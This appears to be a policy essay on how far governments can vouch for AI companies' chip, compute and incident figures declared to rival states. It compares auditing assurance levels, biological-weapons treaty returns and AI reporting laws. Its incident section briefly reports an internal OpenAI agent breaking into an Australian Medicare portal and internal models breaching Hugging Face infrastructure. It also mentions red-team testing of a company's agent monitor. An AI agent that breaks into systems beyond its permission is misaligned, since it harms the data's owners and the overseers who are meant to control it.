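# Levels of Assurance Behind Company AI Figures That Governments Declare to Other States

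## What a government vouches for when it passes on a company's AI figures

A declaration is a statement of facts that one state gives to another, often a rival, so that the other can judge how far to rely on its conduct. Rival powers have long exchanged declarations about weapons. A declaration about artificial intelligence would cover how many AI chips are in a country's data centres, how much computation went into its largest models, how those models did on tests for dangerous abilities, and whether any of them has caused a serious incident. Private companies hold nearly all of these facts, so a government that declares them is mostly passing on company figures. How useful the declaration is to the other state depends a good deal on what the government did with those figures before sending them.

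In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Much of the information either government might share through such a channel would first have to come from a company.

### Three parties and the path of a figure

A declared figure is a single quantity, test result or statement (such as "no serious incident") in a declaration. The company produces the figure, the vouching government passes it to another state and says how far it stands behind it, and the recipient state decides how far to rely on it. The assurer is whoever checks the figure along the way. It may be a government office, an audit firm, a testing institute or an international inspectorate.

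*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes verification using two roles from computer security, a Prover who tries to show compliance and a Verifier who checks it. The Prover can be a private institution or a government that constrains the companies on its territory. The company and the government are worth treating separately, though, because the government is the Verifier toward the company and the Prover toward the rival state. It can hardly prove the company's figures to the rival if it has not verified them itself.

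A figure for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would start as machine records of which chips ran which job and for how long. An engineer converts the records into a number of operations, and legal or policy staff put that number into a filing. A government office receives the filing and perhaps merges it with those of other companies, and a ministry then writes the declaration. The rival state's analysts get one line of text. Some of the evidence is left out at each handover, so the officials who present the figure may never have seen the original records.

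Parts of the path from company to national government already exist in American state law. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared American and European rules on advanced AI as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. California's Attorney General or its Office of Emergency Services may send these reports on to the federal government. But the laws require only summaries, without evaluation data, methods or raw incident logs, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking whether a summary matches what happens inside the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that Illinois has gone further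 with SB 315, which requires a yearly independent audit of compliance.

Information about incidents can also reach governments late. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email the next day, but the Prime Minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived, three months after the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted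 that it should have handled its response better. If a government had declared "no serious incident" at the end of June on the company's word, the statement would have been wrong even though, as far as the documents show, nobody would have been lying.

### Facts the government does not own

A state that declares its own missiles is describing things it bought, stores and guards, and its officers can count them. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, as Baker and colleagues recall, and verified each other's compliance directly. If such a declaration was wrong, the state had either miscounted its own property or lied about it. A declaration about AI can also be wrong because the government accepted a company's incorrect figures.

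A government often has little to go on besides the company's own figures. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of this information as one of the main difficulties policymakers face. The gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. These models don't generate the user reports, outside research and press coverage that a public product does, so regulators, according to Kwon and Casper, cannot reliably work out for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do.

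Legal powers to demand documents are of limited help. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill of 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, but officials would already have to know whom to ask and for what. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where the American regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

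A government cannot easily get this knowledge from outsiders either. Charnock and colleagues report that most outside testers have reached AI models through external interfaces, without seeing the systems that developers run internally. The exceptions are recent and small. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigators could not query the model involved. More checking should follow, since six American companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says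 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It is less clear whether those auditors will examine the sort of figures a rival would ask for.

When a company's violation comes to light, the rival state has to decide whether the host government was behind it. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could settle this, because a host government should usually spot a violation on its territory before an international verifier does, so its failure to report one could indicate complicity. Under such a rule, a government that forwards a false figure in good faith could appear complicit.

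### What an assurer can measure and what rests on judgement

Of the things a company might report, AI chips are the most like missiles, because they are physical objects that an inspector can count. The count still depends on how "AI chip" is defined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, leaves a more precise definition to an annex. It covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips.

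Training compute is also measurable, although it must be calculated, either from chips, running time and efficiency or from the model's architecture and the amount of training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its example of a property that an auditor can confirm as true or false. Some cases require judgement, such as whether to count an abandoned run or further training of a finished model. The draft treaty sets a separate threshold for such further training.

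The score on a dangerous-capability test is measured, but what it means is a matter of opinion. Baker and colleagues caution that existing tests of both risks and safeguards are limited. Brundage and colleagues show how narrow an honest finding can be. In their sample conclusion, a three-week evaluation through an external interface finds no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Such a test can miss abilities that appear only with more sophisticated prompting. A declaration that shortened the conclusion to "the model cannot assist with cyberattacks" would be making a broader claim that nobody tested.

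With security measures, too, an assurer can establish whether a particular control exists, such as a requirement for a second person's approval before an employee copies model weights. Whether all the controls together would stop a capable intelligence service is a matter of expert opinion. The visible controls can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that protects its public interface well but leaves its weight storage and training infrastructure comparatively exposed.

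Figures on serious incidents depend most on judgement, because someone has to notice each event and then decide that it was serious. OpenAI's email to Services Australia concerned a "security vulnerability" and reported no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records. The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Companies have similar discretion over other disclosures. Kwon and Casper point out that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the developer judges whether a model has changed enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety.

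### An invented example

The following declaration is invented, and no company or government has made it. A company reports three figures to its government for one year, and the government declares them to a rival:

- The company holds 100,000 accelerators (AI chips) in 1,000 racks.
- Its largest training run took about 3.1 × 10^26 operations.
- It had no serious incident.

The training figure comes from a multiplication. Each chip can perform a peak of 10^15 operations per second. The training run achieved only 40% of that speed, a share engineers call utilisation, and lasted 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds.

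100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

Any error in an input carries directly into the result. If utilisation was really 30%, the run took 2.3 × 10^26 operations. Baker and colleagues estimated that frontier development used on the order of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so the invented company is a large developer but probably not among the very largest now.

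### Error, deception and omission

Each of the three figures could be wrong by mistake or on purpose. A mistake might happen because the asset register still lists 2,000 chips that went back to the supplier, or because an engineer assumed 40% utilisation without looking at the logs. Deception is harder to catch because the deceiver prepares for the check. Careless records tend to contradict one another, and a patient reader will find the contradictions, but someone who forges a training log will try to make the electricity bills match it, at least if they expect anyone to ask for the bills.

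Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for audits of whole AI companies reflects this difference. Audits at the two lower levels can detect some errors but are less likely to detect fraud. Only the highest level would let an auditor rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither of the top two levels was feasible yet.

The protection a government's check provides also depends on who is deceiving whom. If a company misleads its own government, a competent check by that government protects both states. But the company and the government may together mislead the rival state receiving the figures. The government's own check offers no protection against that, however thorough it is, so the rival state would need an assurer it has its own reasons to trust.

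A declaration must be both correct, meaning that its figures are true, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. Baker and colleagues organise their whole scheme around this distinction. A verifier must establish that the declared uses of computing power are what the declaring side claims, and separately that there are no undeclared uses on known or hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues treat the scheme as roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected.

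Completeness is usually the harder of the two to check. An assurer who visits all 1,000 racks of the invented company and finds 100 chips in each has confirmed the chip figure for those racks, but not whether the company has more chips in a second building. The training figure has a similar gap. The declared run kept the chips busy for 90 days. At the same pace, they could perform another 9.5 × 10^26 operations in the remaining 275 days of the year, about three times the declared run. The company may well have used all of that capacity to serve customers, but the three figures do not establish this. Calling the declared run the "largest" is therefore also a claim about completeness. "No serious incident" is purely a claim about completeness, and there is no object for an inspector to examine. Omissions can also be innocent, as when a company has not yet found a breach in its own logs.

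### Four levels of checking

What a government can honestly vouch for depends on what somebody did with the figure before it left the country.

| Level | What happens to the figure | What the government can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through reporting | The government forwards it without checking whether it is true. | The company reported it. |
| Documentary review | An assurer checks it against documents and records, without direct testing. | The paperwork is complete, adds up and is consistent with the figure. |
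| Limited assurance | An assurer tests it to a limited but meaningful depth. | Nothing came to the assurer's attention to suggest that it is wrong. |
| Independently verified attestation | The company signs it, and an assurer confirms it on evidence the company does not control. | An assurer holds, with at least reasonable assurance, that it is free of material misstatement. |

Reasonable assurance, a term from auditing standards, sits above limited assurance and is the minimum depth of checking for the top level. The assurer gives a positive opinion that the figure is free of material misstatement, meaning any error or omission large enough to change what a user of the figure would decide. The top level also depends on where the evidence comes from. An audit firm might check the invented company's purchase records, rack inventories and logs thoroughly enough to give reasonable assurance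 on the 100,000 chips. But if the company had produced and kept all those records itself, the figure would still fall short of an independently verified attestation.

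## How auditing standards grade confidence in a statement

Accountants have long dealt with a similar problem, in which a reader who never sees a company's books has to judge how much an outsider's signature adds to the credibility of its figures. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for this work that accountants use around the world. They cover four services relevant here: compilation, agreed-upon procedures, limited assurance and reasonable assurance. Compilation and agreed-upon procedures give the reader no assurance, even though a professional accountant signs the report.

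### Compilation and agreed-upon procedures

In a compilation, an accountant helps a company's managers turn their records and explanations into a properly presented report, following the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Related Services 4410 (Revised)*. The accountant has no duty to verify that the information is accurate or complete, and the accountant's report must tell readers so. That report states that the accountant compiled the information from what management provided, and it gives no opinion of any kind. The standard is about financial information, but accountants may adapt it to greenhouse gas statements or statistical returns, so they could compile an AI filing in the same way.

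Suppose an accountant compiled the chip figure for the invented company with 100,000 accelerators. The accountant would add up the entries in the asset register and present the total under the right heading. If the register still listed 2,000 chips the company had returned to the supplier, the total would include them.

The accountant must read the finished report with some knowledge of the business in mind. If the records look incomplete or wrong, the accountant must ask for corrections, and must withdraw if management refuses to correct a misleading figure. But IFAC requires the accountant to explain the withdrawal only to the company's managers and board, so an outside reader might never learn the reason for it.

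In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant performs only the checks that the accountant and the client listed beforehand. The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) includes a sample report for a client that wants to know whether a year's purchases followed its procurement rules. The accountant obtains a list of 125 contracts, identifies 37 worth more than $25,000, and compares each of these with the bidding records. For 36 of them, at least three approved contractors had bid. The remaining contract, worth $65,000, was not put out to bid, which management attributed to an emergency. The accountant reports these findings and leaves the reader to judge whether the purchasing was sound and the emergency genuine.

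A second accountant who repeated the steps should reach equivalent findings. The IAASB therefore warns against phrases such as "we certify" and "we verify", which wrongly suggest that the accountant has formed an opinion. The accountant must also state in the report that further procedures might have revealed other matters, and must not claim that the chosen procedures were appropriate. The international ethics code for accountants does not require independence from the client for this service, although national law or a contract may.

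The weak point is the choice of steps. The invented company could ask an accountant to match the serial numbers in 50 racks against purchase invoices, and the accountant could report that all 50 matched. If the company had picked those racks because it knew the others were half empty, the report would still be true. An accountant who knows that the client selected the procedures to bias the reader must refuse the job, but one who doesn't suspect it has done nothing wrong.

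### Limited and reasonable assurance

In an assurance engagement, the assurer decides how much work is enough and takes responsibility for a conclusion. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on almost anything other than historical financial information, so it is the natural standard for a figure about AI. Paragraph 12 defines two levels of assurance by how much "engagement risk" remains after the work is done. Engagement risk is the risk that the assurer reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated.

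For reasonable assurance, the assurer must reduce engagement risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the risk may be higher, but the assurance must still be "meaningful", which means likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The IAASB accepts that limited assurance can lie anywhere from just above this low minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so two figures both labelled as limited assurance may have received very different amounts of checking. The assurer therefore has to summarise the work in the report, ordinarily in more detail than for reasonable assurance, and warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

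At the limited level, the assurer identifies where a material misstatement is likely and concentrates on those areas. Much of the work may be asking staff questions and looking for implausible trends and ratios, perhaps in quarterly rather than monthly data. The assurer may examine fewer items and obtain little or no evidence from outside the company. Reasonable assurance requires a proper assessment of the risks. The assurer must study the company's internal controls over the figure, which are the routines meant to prevent and correct errors, and must do more than ask staff whether they exist. To rely on a control, the assurer must have evidence that it works.

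For the invented company's chips, an assurer at the limited level might interview the data-centre managers, compare the declared total with quarterly electricity use, and visit a few racks. An assurer at the reasonable level would probably also confirm deliveries with the supplier, test how the company records returned chips, and count many more racks.

The wording of the conclusion depends on the depth of the work. For reasonable assurance, the assurer gives a positive opinion that the company's chip figure is fairly stated in all material respects. The conclusion for limited assurance is negative, with the assurer reporting that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the figure is materially wrong. The two wordings are easy to confuse, and researchers have run experiments on how readers understand them.

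During the revision of the standard, some respondents asked the IAASB to adopt the labels "positive assurance" and "negative assurance". According to its *Basis for Conclusions* (2013), the board declined because it thought such labels made limited assurance sound weaker than it is, and that a summary of the work would be more useful to readers than any label. The board kept the word "positive" only to describe the form of a reasonable assurance conclusion.

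An assurer cannot use the negative form to get around a lack of evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, the assurer must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw, even if nothing suspicious has turned up. If something suspicious does turn up, the assurer must pursue it far enough to decide whether the figure is materially wrong. The IAASB also forbids an assurer to switch from reasonable to limited assurance because there is not enough evidence for reasonable assurance. A government might well be tempted to make this switch if it had promised a rival reasonable assurance on a figure and then met resistance from the company.

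### Criteria, evidence, materiality and scepticism

An assurer always measures a statement against criteria, such as the definition of an AI chip or the rules for counting training compute. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the users of the report must have access to them. In an example from the IAASB, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, another by repeat purchases within three months, and both might report their figures correctly.

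An assurer needs suitable criteria at every level of assurance. This matters most for the invented company's statement that it had no serious incident. If nobody has defined "serious", an assurer can't give even limited assurance on the statement. The assurer could perhaps report on something narrower, such as whether the company logged any unauthorised access to its model weights.

More evidence may not make up for poor quality. As a rule, evidence from outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside, and what the assurer sees directly is more reliable than what someone describes. A delivery record that the assurer gets straight from the chip supplier is therefore better evidence than the company's own copy. The IAASB also notes that assurance about a period is generally harder to obtain than assurance about a single moment. Of the three invented figures, the chip count covers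 one day, the training run 90 days, and the absence of serious incidents a whole year.

Materiality depends on the decisions users need to make, so the threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor looks for errors of the same size but less thoroughly.

Whether an error is material depends on context as well as size. An extra 2,000 chips in a total of 100,000 would probably not change a rival's view of the company. But if an agreement between the two states capped training runs at 3 × 10^26 operations, an overstatement of a few percent could move a run's reported size across the limit, which would make the error material. Small errors can also add up to a material one, so the IAASB suggests that assurers plan their work around an amount lower than the materiality threshold.

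Professional scepticism means that assurers keep a questioning mind, stay alert to signs of misstatement and examine evidence critically, even if the company's staff have been honest in the past. They must consider how reliable their evidence is, but the IAASB allows them to accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to think otherwise or their job is specifically to establish authenticity. A rival state should know about this limit, because its own intelligence analysts might start by assuming forgery, which the standard does not require assurers to do.

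### Putting numbers on the risk

Auditors of financial statements often present the remaining risk as a multiplication:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a figure would be materially wrong if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct the error. Detection risk is the chance that the assurer then misses it. The assurer directly influences only detection risk.

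Take the invented company's training figure. It depends on a utilisation rate that engineers can easily get wrong, so let inherent risk be 0.8. A second engineer checks the calculation and catches half of such errors, which makes control risk 0.5. Before the assurer arrives, there is a chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 that the figure is materially wrong. The assurer can now work backwards from a target:

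- For an audit risk of 5%, detection risk may be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125.
- For an audit risk of 30%, detection risk may be as high as 0.30 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75.

To meet the 5% target, the assurer needs procedures that would catch seven out of eight material errors, while catching one in four is enough to meet the 30% target.

The recipient state, however, will want to know how likely the figure is to be wrong once the assurer has reported no problem. Assume that the assurer never raises a false alarm. Under the 5% target, the figure is right in 60% of cases and the assurer misses an error in another 5%, so 65% of cases end in a clean report. About 8% of those reports (5 out of 65) are wrong. Under the 30% target, 90% of cases end in a clean report, and a third of those reports are wrong. The weaker check therefore lowers the chance of error only from 40% to 33%.

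*ISAE 3000* sets no such percentages, so a government that described limited assurance as "70% certain" would be inventing the number. The 5% is a common textbook value for an audit, and the 30% is only illustrative. The IAASB names the same three components of risk but does not multiply them, and it treats assessing them as a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement. Some respondents to the revision wanted the two levels to be at least labelled "high" and "moderate". The IAASB also rejected this, because neither the board nor practitioners could state precise levels across so many kinds of subject.

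The model also works poorly when managers lie, because deception can raise several risks together that look separate when people make honest mistakes. If the managers in charge of the controls want a false figure to survive, the controls give no protection and control risk rises to 1. Those managers will also prepare the records the assurer sees, so detection risk rises too. Suppose, again with invented inputs, that detection risk rises from 0.125 to 0.5 while inherent risk stays at 0.8. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%, in an engagement the assurer planned for a risk of 5%.

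### What accountants mean by "attestation"

In *ISAE 3000*, "attestation" has a narrower meaning than the strong confirmation the word suggests. In an attestation engagement, somebody other than the assurer, usually the company itself, measures the subject. In a direct engagement, the assurer does the measuring. An audit firm that checks the invented company's count of its own chips is doing an attestation engagement. If the firm instead goes through the racks and produces its own total, the engagement is direct.

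The terms "attestation" and "direct" don't indicate how deep the work went, because an assurer can carry out either kind of engagement at the limited or the reasonable level. If a declaration described a figure only as "subject to an attestation engagement", the rival state would know that the company had produced the number and an outsider had looked at it, but the outsider might have spent only two days asking questions.

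A company could therefore comply with *ISAE 3000* and call the result an attestation, but still fall well short of an independently verified attestation, the highest of the four levels of checking for declared figures.

Direct engagements are likely to be common in AI, because a testing institute that runs its own dangerous-capability tests is itself measuring the model. The accounting standards offer less help with these engagements. The IAASB tried to cover both types in one standard, but public-sector auditors objected that its concepts did not suit direct work, and other respondents doubted whether assurers could be independent of a measurement they had made themselves. The board eventually wrote the requirements for attestation engagements only and left assurers free to adapt them. A testing institute may therefore need a second body to check its results, much as an audit firm checks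 a company's.

### How the professional services fit the four levels

Each level of checking for declared figures has a nearest relative among the accountants' services, but none of the pairs matches exactly.

| Level of checking | Nearest professional service | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through reporting | Compilation | An accountant must withdraw if management refuses to correct a misleading figure. A government that only forwards figures need not even read them critically. |
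| Documentary review | Agreed-upon procedures | The accountant lists findings and draws no conclusion. A documentary review ends in a conclusion about whether the paperwork is complete and consistent. |
| Limited assurance | Limited assurance | The depth and wording match, but an AI testing institute may not follow the accountants' rules on ethics and quality control. |
| Independently verified attestation | Reasonable assurance on a figure that the company measured | The IAASB regards outside evidence as more reliable but does not insist on it. |

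The name "documentary review" can mislead accountants, for whom a "review" may mean a limited assurance engagement. The IAASB warns against using the word for agreed-upon procedures. A government that has only compared documents should say so explicitly.

Under *ISAE 3000*, an assurer whose report covers several matters may give a separate conclusion on each, at different levels of assurance. This approach transfers well to AI figures. The invented company could have reasonable assurance on its chips, limited assurance on its training run and none on its incidents. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, by contrast, grade the audit of a whole company.

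The standards fit less well where they assume conditions that may not hold between rival states. One is that the parties agree on criteria. If the vouching government counts only the newest accelerators as AI chips and the recipient state also counts older ones, even a flawless opinion on the total will mislead the recipient. The IAASB considers it desirable that users acknowledge any specially designed criteria as suitable for their purposes. Two states could do this by negotiating definitions before the first declaration, although they would have to update them often as the technology changed.

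The standards are also written for cooperative clients. Before accepting the work, the assurer must expect to obtain the necessary evidence, and may ask the company to agree to open all relevant records and give unrestricted access to staff. Near the end, the assurer asks for a written statement that the company has handed over everything relevant that it knows of. This statement cannot replace other evidence, and it is of very little use if the company is hiding a second building full of chips. The IAASB also considers engagements that go ahead against a company's wishes, for example under a court order. The assurer may then lack sufficient evidence and have to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. Investors would probably take an auditor's withdrawal as a warning, but a rival state could read it either as a sign of cheating or as just a dispute over trade secrets.

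Finally, an assurance report is useful only to a reader who trusts the assurer. Accountants support that trust with a code of ethics, rules on independence and quality control within their firms. Other competent professionals may use *ISAE 3000* if they meet requirements at least as demanding. But a rival state has little reason to rely on a firm that the vouching government licenses and might be able to pressure. That state could hire a firm itself, since the IAASB allows the users of a report to engage the assurer. The firm would still need the company to give it access.

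The recipient's own inspectors would not count as assurers under the standard, because an assurer cannot also be an intended user of the report. This rule makes sense in commerce, where many people with different interests rely on the same report, but less sense between two rivals, one of which may trust only its own inspectors. The accountants' standards are therefore a good guide to how deep a check should go and how to word the result, but a poor guide to who should do it.

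### Sustainability reports and the cost of going deeper

Company sustainability reporting is probably the closest precedent for large-scale assurance of figures like these. An emissions total, like a training-compute figure, must be calculated from activity records and assumptions. In September 2024 the IAASB approved a dedicated standard for sustainability assurance, ISSA 5000, which covers both limited and reasonable assurance. It applies to periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, though assurers may adopt it earlier. According to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*, it will replace *ISAE 3000* as the global framework for sustainability assurance. The magazine cites a report, co-written by the accounting body AICPA & CIMA, that 99% of the world's largest audit firms used *ISAE 3000* or a national equivalent in 2021. *ISAE 3000* remains the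 general standard for other subjects, so it would still cover a figure about AI chips.

The European Union's 2022 directive on corporate sustainability reporting required limited assurance at first and provided for a later move to reasonable assurance if the European Commission found this feasible. In February 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the later move to spare companies higher assurance costs, and the EU dropped it in amendments adopted in early 2026.

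This suggests that reasonable assurance is expensive enough for lawmakers to give it up even where an established profession can provide it. The evidence is not very strong, because the same amendments also exempted most companies from reporting. Lawmakers were cutting paperwork generally and did not weigh the price of deeper checks against a specific danger from wrong figures. Governments that exchange AI declarations would deal with far fewer companies, and a wrong figure could do more harm. They could afford reasonable assurance on a few figures without requiring it for all of them.

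## Forwarding a company's figure unchecked

In pass-through reporting, a government sends a company's figure to the rival state without checking it. This takes few resources, so two governments that had never exchanged AI figures would probably start with it. International bodies already run two systems that work in much the same way, one for biological research and one for AI companies' safety practices.

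### From the request to the declaration

The government must first ask for the figure, or a law must require the company to report it. The answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. If an official asks how many accelerators the company "owns", the invented company can answer 100,000 and leave out any chips it rents from a cloud provider.

The company then submits its answer, ideally signed by a named officer. Its lawyers often add qualifications such as "approximately" or "to the best of our knowledge". An official records who sent the filing, when, and which period it covers. The official may send back an incomplete form, but does not ask for logs or invoices.

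The government then collates the companies' figures, which can introduce errors even if every company has reported correctly. Suppose the invented company leases 20,000 of its 100,000 chips to a second developer, which has 50,000 of its own. The first company reports the chips it owns, and the second reports the 70,000 it uses. The government adds the two figures and declares 170,000 chips, although there are only 150,000.

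Finally, when a ministry transmits the declaration, it tends to drop the qualifications and the company's name. "The company reported a run of about 3.1 × 10^26 operations" becomes "the largest training run took 3.1 × 10^26 operations", so the state asserts as fact a figure that it was only told.

### What the government can truthfully say

An honest declaration at this level would read something like this:

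> On 20 January 2027, the company told us that it held 100,000 accelerators on 31 December 2026. Its chief financial officer signed the statement. The company faces a fine if it knowingly made a false statement. We have not checked the figure.

The government knows each of these things first-hand. It does not know that the company holds 100,000 accelerators, so it can't state that as fact. It also can't say that its own records "confirm" the number if those records are just the company's filing.

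A phrase like "we have no reason to doubt this figure" is also risky. It closely resembles the conclusion of a limited assurance report, in which an assurer has looked for problems and found none, but here nobody has looked. If the government does have a reason for doubt, such as customs data showing far larger chip imports, forwarding the figure without comment would mislead the rival even though every word was true.

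The government can say that the company reported no incidents, but not that none occurred. It should also distinguish a company that answered "none" from one that did not answer.

An unchecked figure still has some use because it commits the company to a number on a particular date. If a satellite image or a former employee later contradicts that number, the rival state can ask about a specific statement.

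### Returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no system to verify that its members comply. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". These exchanges are called confidence-building measures.

A state fills in six forms and a cover sheet by 15 April, describing the previous calendar year. The forms cover:

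- research centres, laboratories and biological defence programmes
- outbreaks of infectious disease
- publication of research results
- legislation and regulations
- past offensive and defensive programmes
- vaccine production facilities

Participation is growing but far from complete. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs counted a record 113 returns in 2024, from 60% of the member states. By August 2025, 35 states had never sent one.

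Nobody in the system is responsible for checking whether a return is true. The convention has no international organisation behind it, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, and relies on a support unit with four core staff (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). The unit receives and distributes the returns and helps states prepare them. Its chief, Daniel Feakes, told a meeting in August 2025 that the returns are no substitute for verification and that states did not design them for assessing compliance (United Nations, 2025, automatic transcript). At the same meeting, Switzerland described the unit's report on the returns as purely statistical and asked for one that also covered their content.

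Other states could check the returns, but few read them regularly. Feakes's unit polled about 60 of the national officials who handle the returns. Of these, 29% never looked at other countries' returns, 30% hardly did, and only 7% did so regularly. Feakes cautioned that the small sample might not be representative. Outside researchers have limited access, since about two-thirds of the 2025 returns were open only to member states. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list a lack of analysis among the system's weaknesses, along with doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate.

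Some of the gaps arise because officials in many countries, according to the United Nations transcript, have no legal authority to demand the information from the laboratories and ministries that hold it. A government in that position cannot tell whether its own return is complete. The choice of questions causes other gaps. Russia complained that states with military biological work abroad do not report it, and proposed a new form to cover such work.

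Russia also told the meeting that it had taken part every year since 1987. In the first years of the exchange, the Soviet Union was running a huge secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The Soviet returns did not expose the programme, but they need not have contained a direct lie about it, because the early forms did not ask about weapons programmes.

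The exchange may still do some good inside each country. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) notes that compiling a return makes ministries talk to one another and helps a government discover what is happening under its own jurisdiction. This benefit could be larger for AI, because governments know so little about it. But the system has been slow to improve. States last made major changes to the forms in 1991, and in August 2026 they were still negotiating how to handle proposals to update them, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes.

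### The Hiroshima AI reporting framework

The second system collects reports directly from companies. In 2023 the G7 group of large advanced economies launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 later asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, to find a way to monitor who followed the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened in February 2025, and a second version followed in May 2026.

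In the first version, set out in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, companies answer questions about how they classify risks, test models before release, protect model weights and share information about incidents. The form has no questions about how many chips a company has, how much computation it used for training or how many incidents it had. The invented company could answer every question fully without giving any of its three figures. At the end, it would tick a box to confirm that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge.

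The OECD lists 25 reports published in 2025 and another 35 in 2026 up to 19 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and so did a preparatory school in Korea. No Chinese company is on the list. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations pledged to use the second version when it came out. One of them, the French developer Mistral AI, had not published a report by 19 November.

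The OECD publishes the reports in full and says that it does not review or verify their content. During the pilot of the second version, its staff undertook to check only that the company was based in an eligible country, that it had answered every question and that its links worked. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a company may lose its place on the public list if its information proves untrue. But someone outside the OECD would have to discover this, because nobody at the OECD assesses the substance.

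A government could truthfully cite such a report to a rival as a public statement by the company, but it would be wrong to present the OECD's publication of the report as a sign that the OECD agreed with it.

### What AI developers must tell governments by law

Legal duties produce more specific information. The main American and European sources are below.

| Rules | What the government receives | When | Must anyone check it before use? |
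|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Normally every three months | No |
| | Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar summaries and incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has reached 10^25 operations of training compute | Within two weeks | No |
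| | Technical documentation, including training compute | On request | No |
| EU code of practice | A report on the model's risks and safeguards | By the time of release | No, though the code calls for outside evaluators in some cases |
| | Reports of serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |

European regulators can go further and demand access to a model to evaluate it themselves.

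These rules would only partly supply the three invented figures. The European Commission could obtain the training figure, and the run, at 3.1 × 10^26 operations, is well over the EU's threshold. California uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers its law covers, but does not require them to report how many operations they used. None of the rules requires a company to report its total stock of chips. A government that wanted to declare that total would need a new law or the company's cooperation.

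The incident reports are hard to compare between countries because the reporting rules cover different things. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) cites a Chinese rule under which providers of generative AI must promptly inform the authorities when they detect illegal content or misuse. California's definition of an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. If each government forwarded its total to the other, China's might consist mainly of banned content and the other of dangerous failures, so the recipient could not tell from either number whose AI was safer.

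The qualitative reports depend heavily on each company's own safety framework, the document describing how it assesses and limits risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies had expanded these frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. A regulator may therefore receive a fuller document but have no more reason to believe it.

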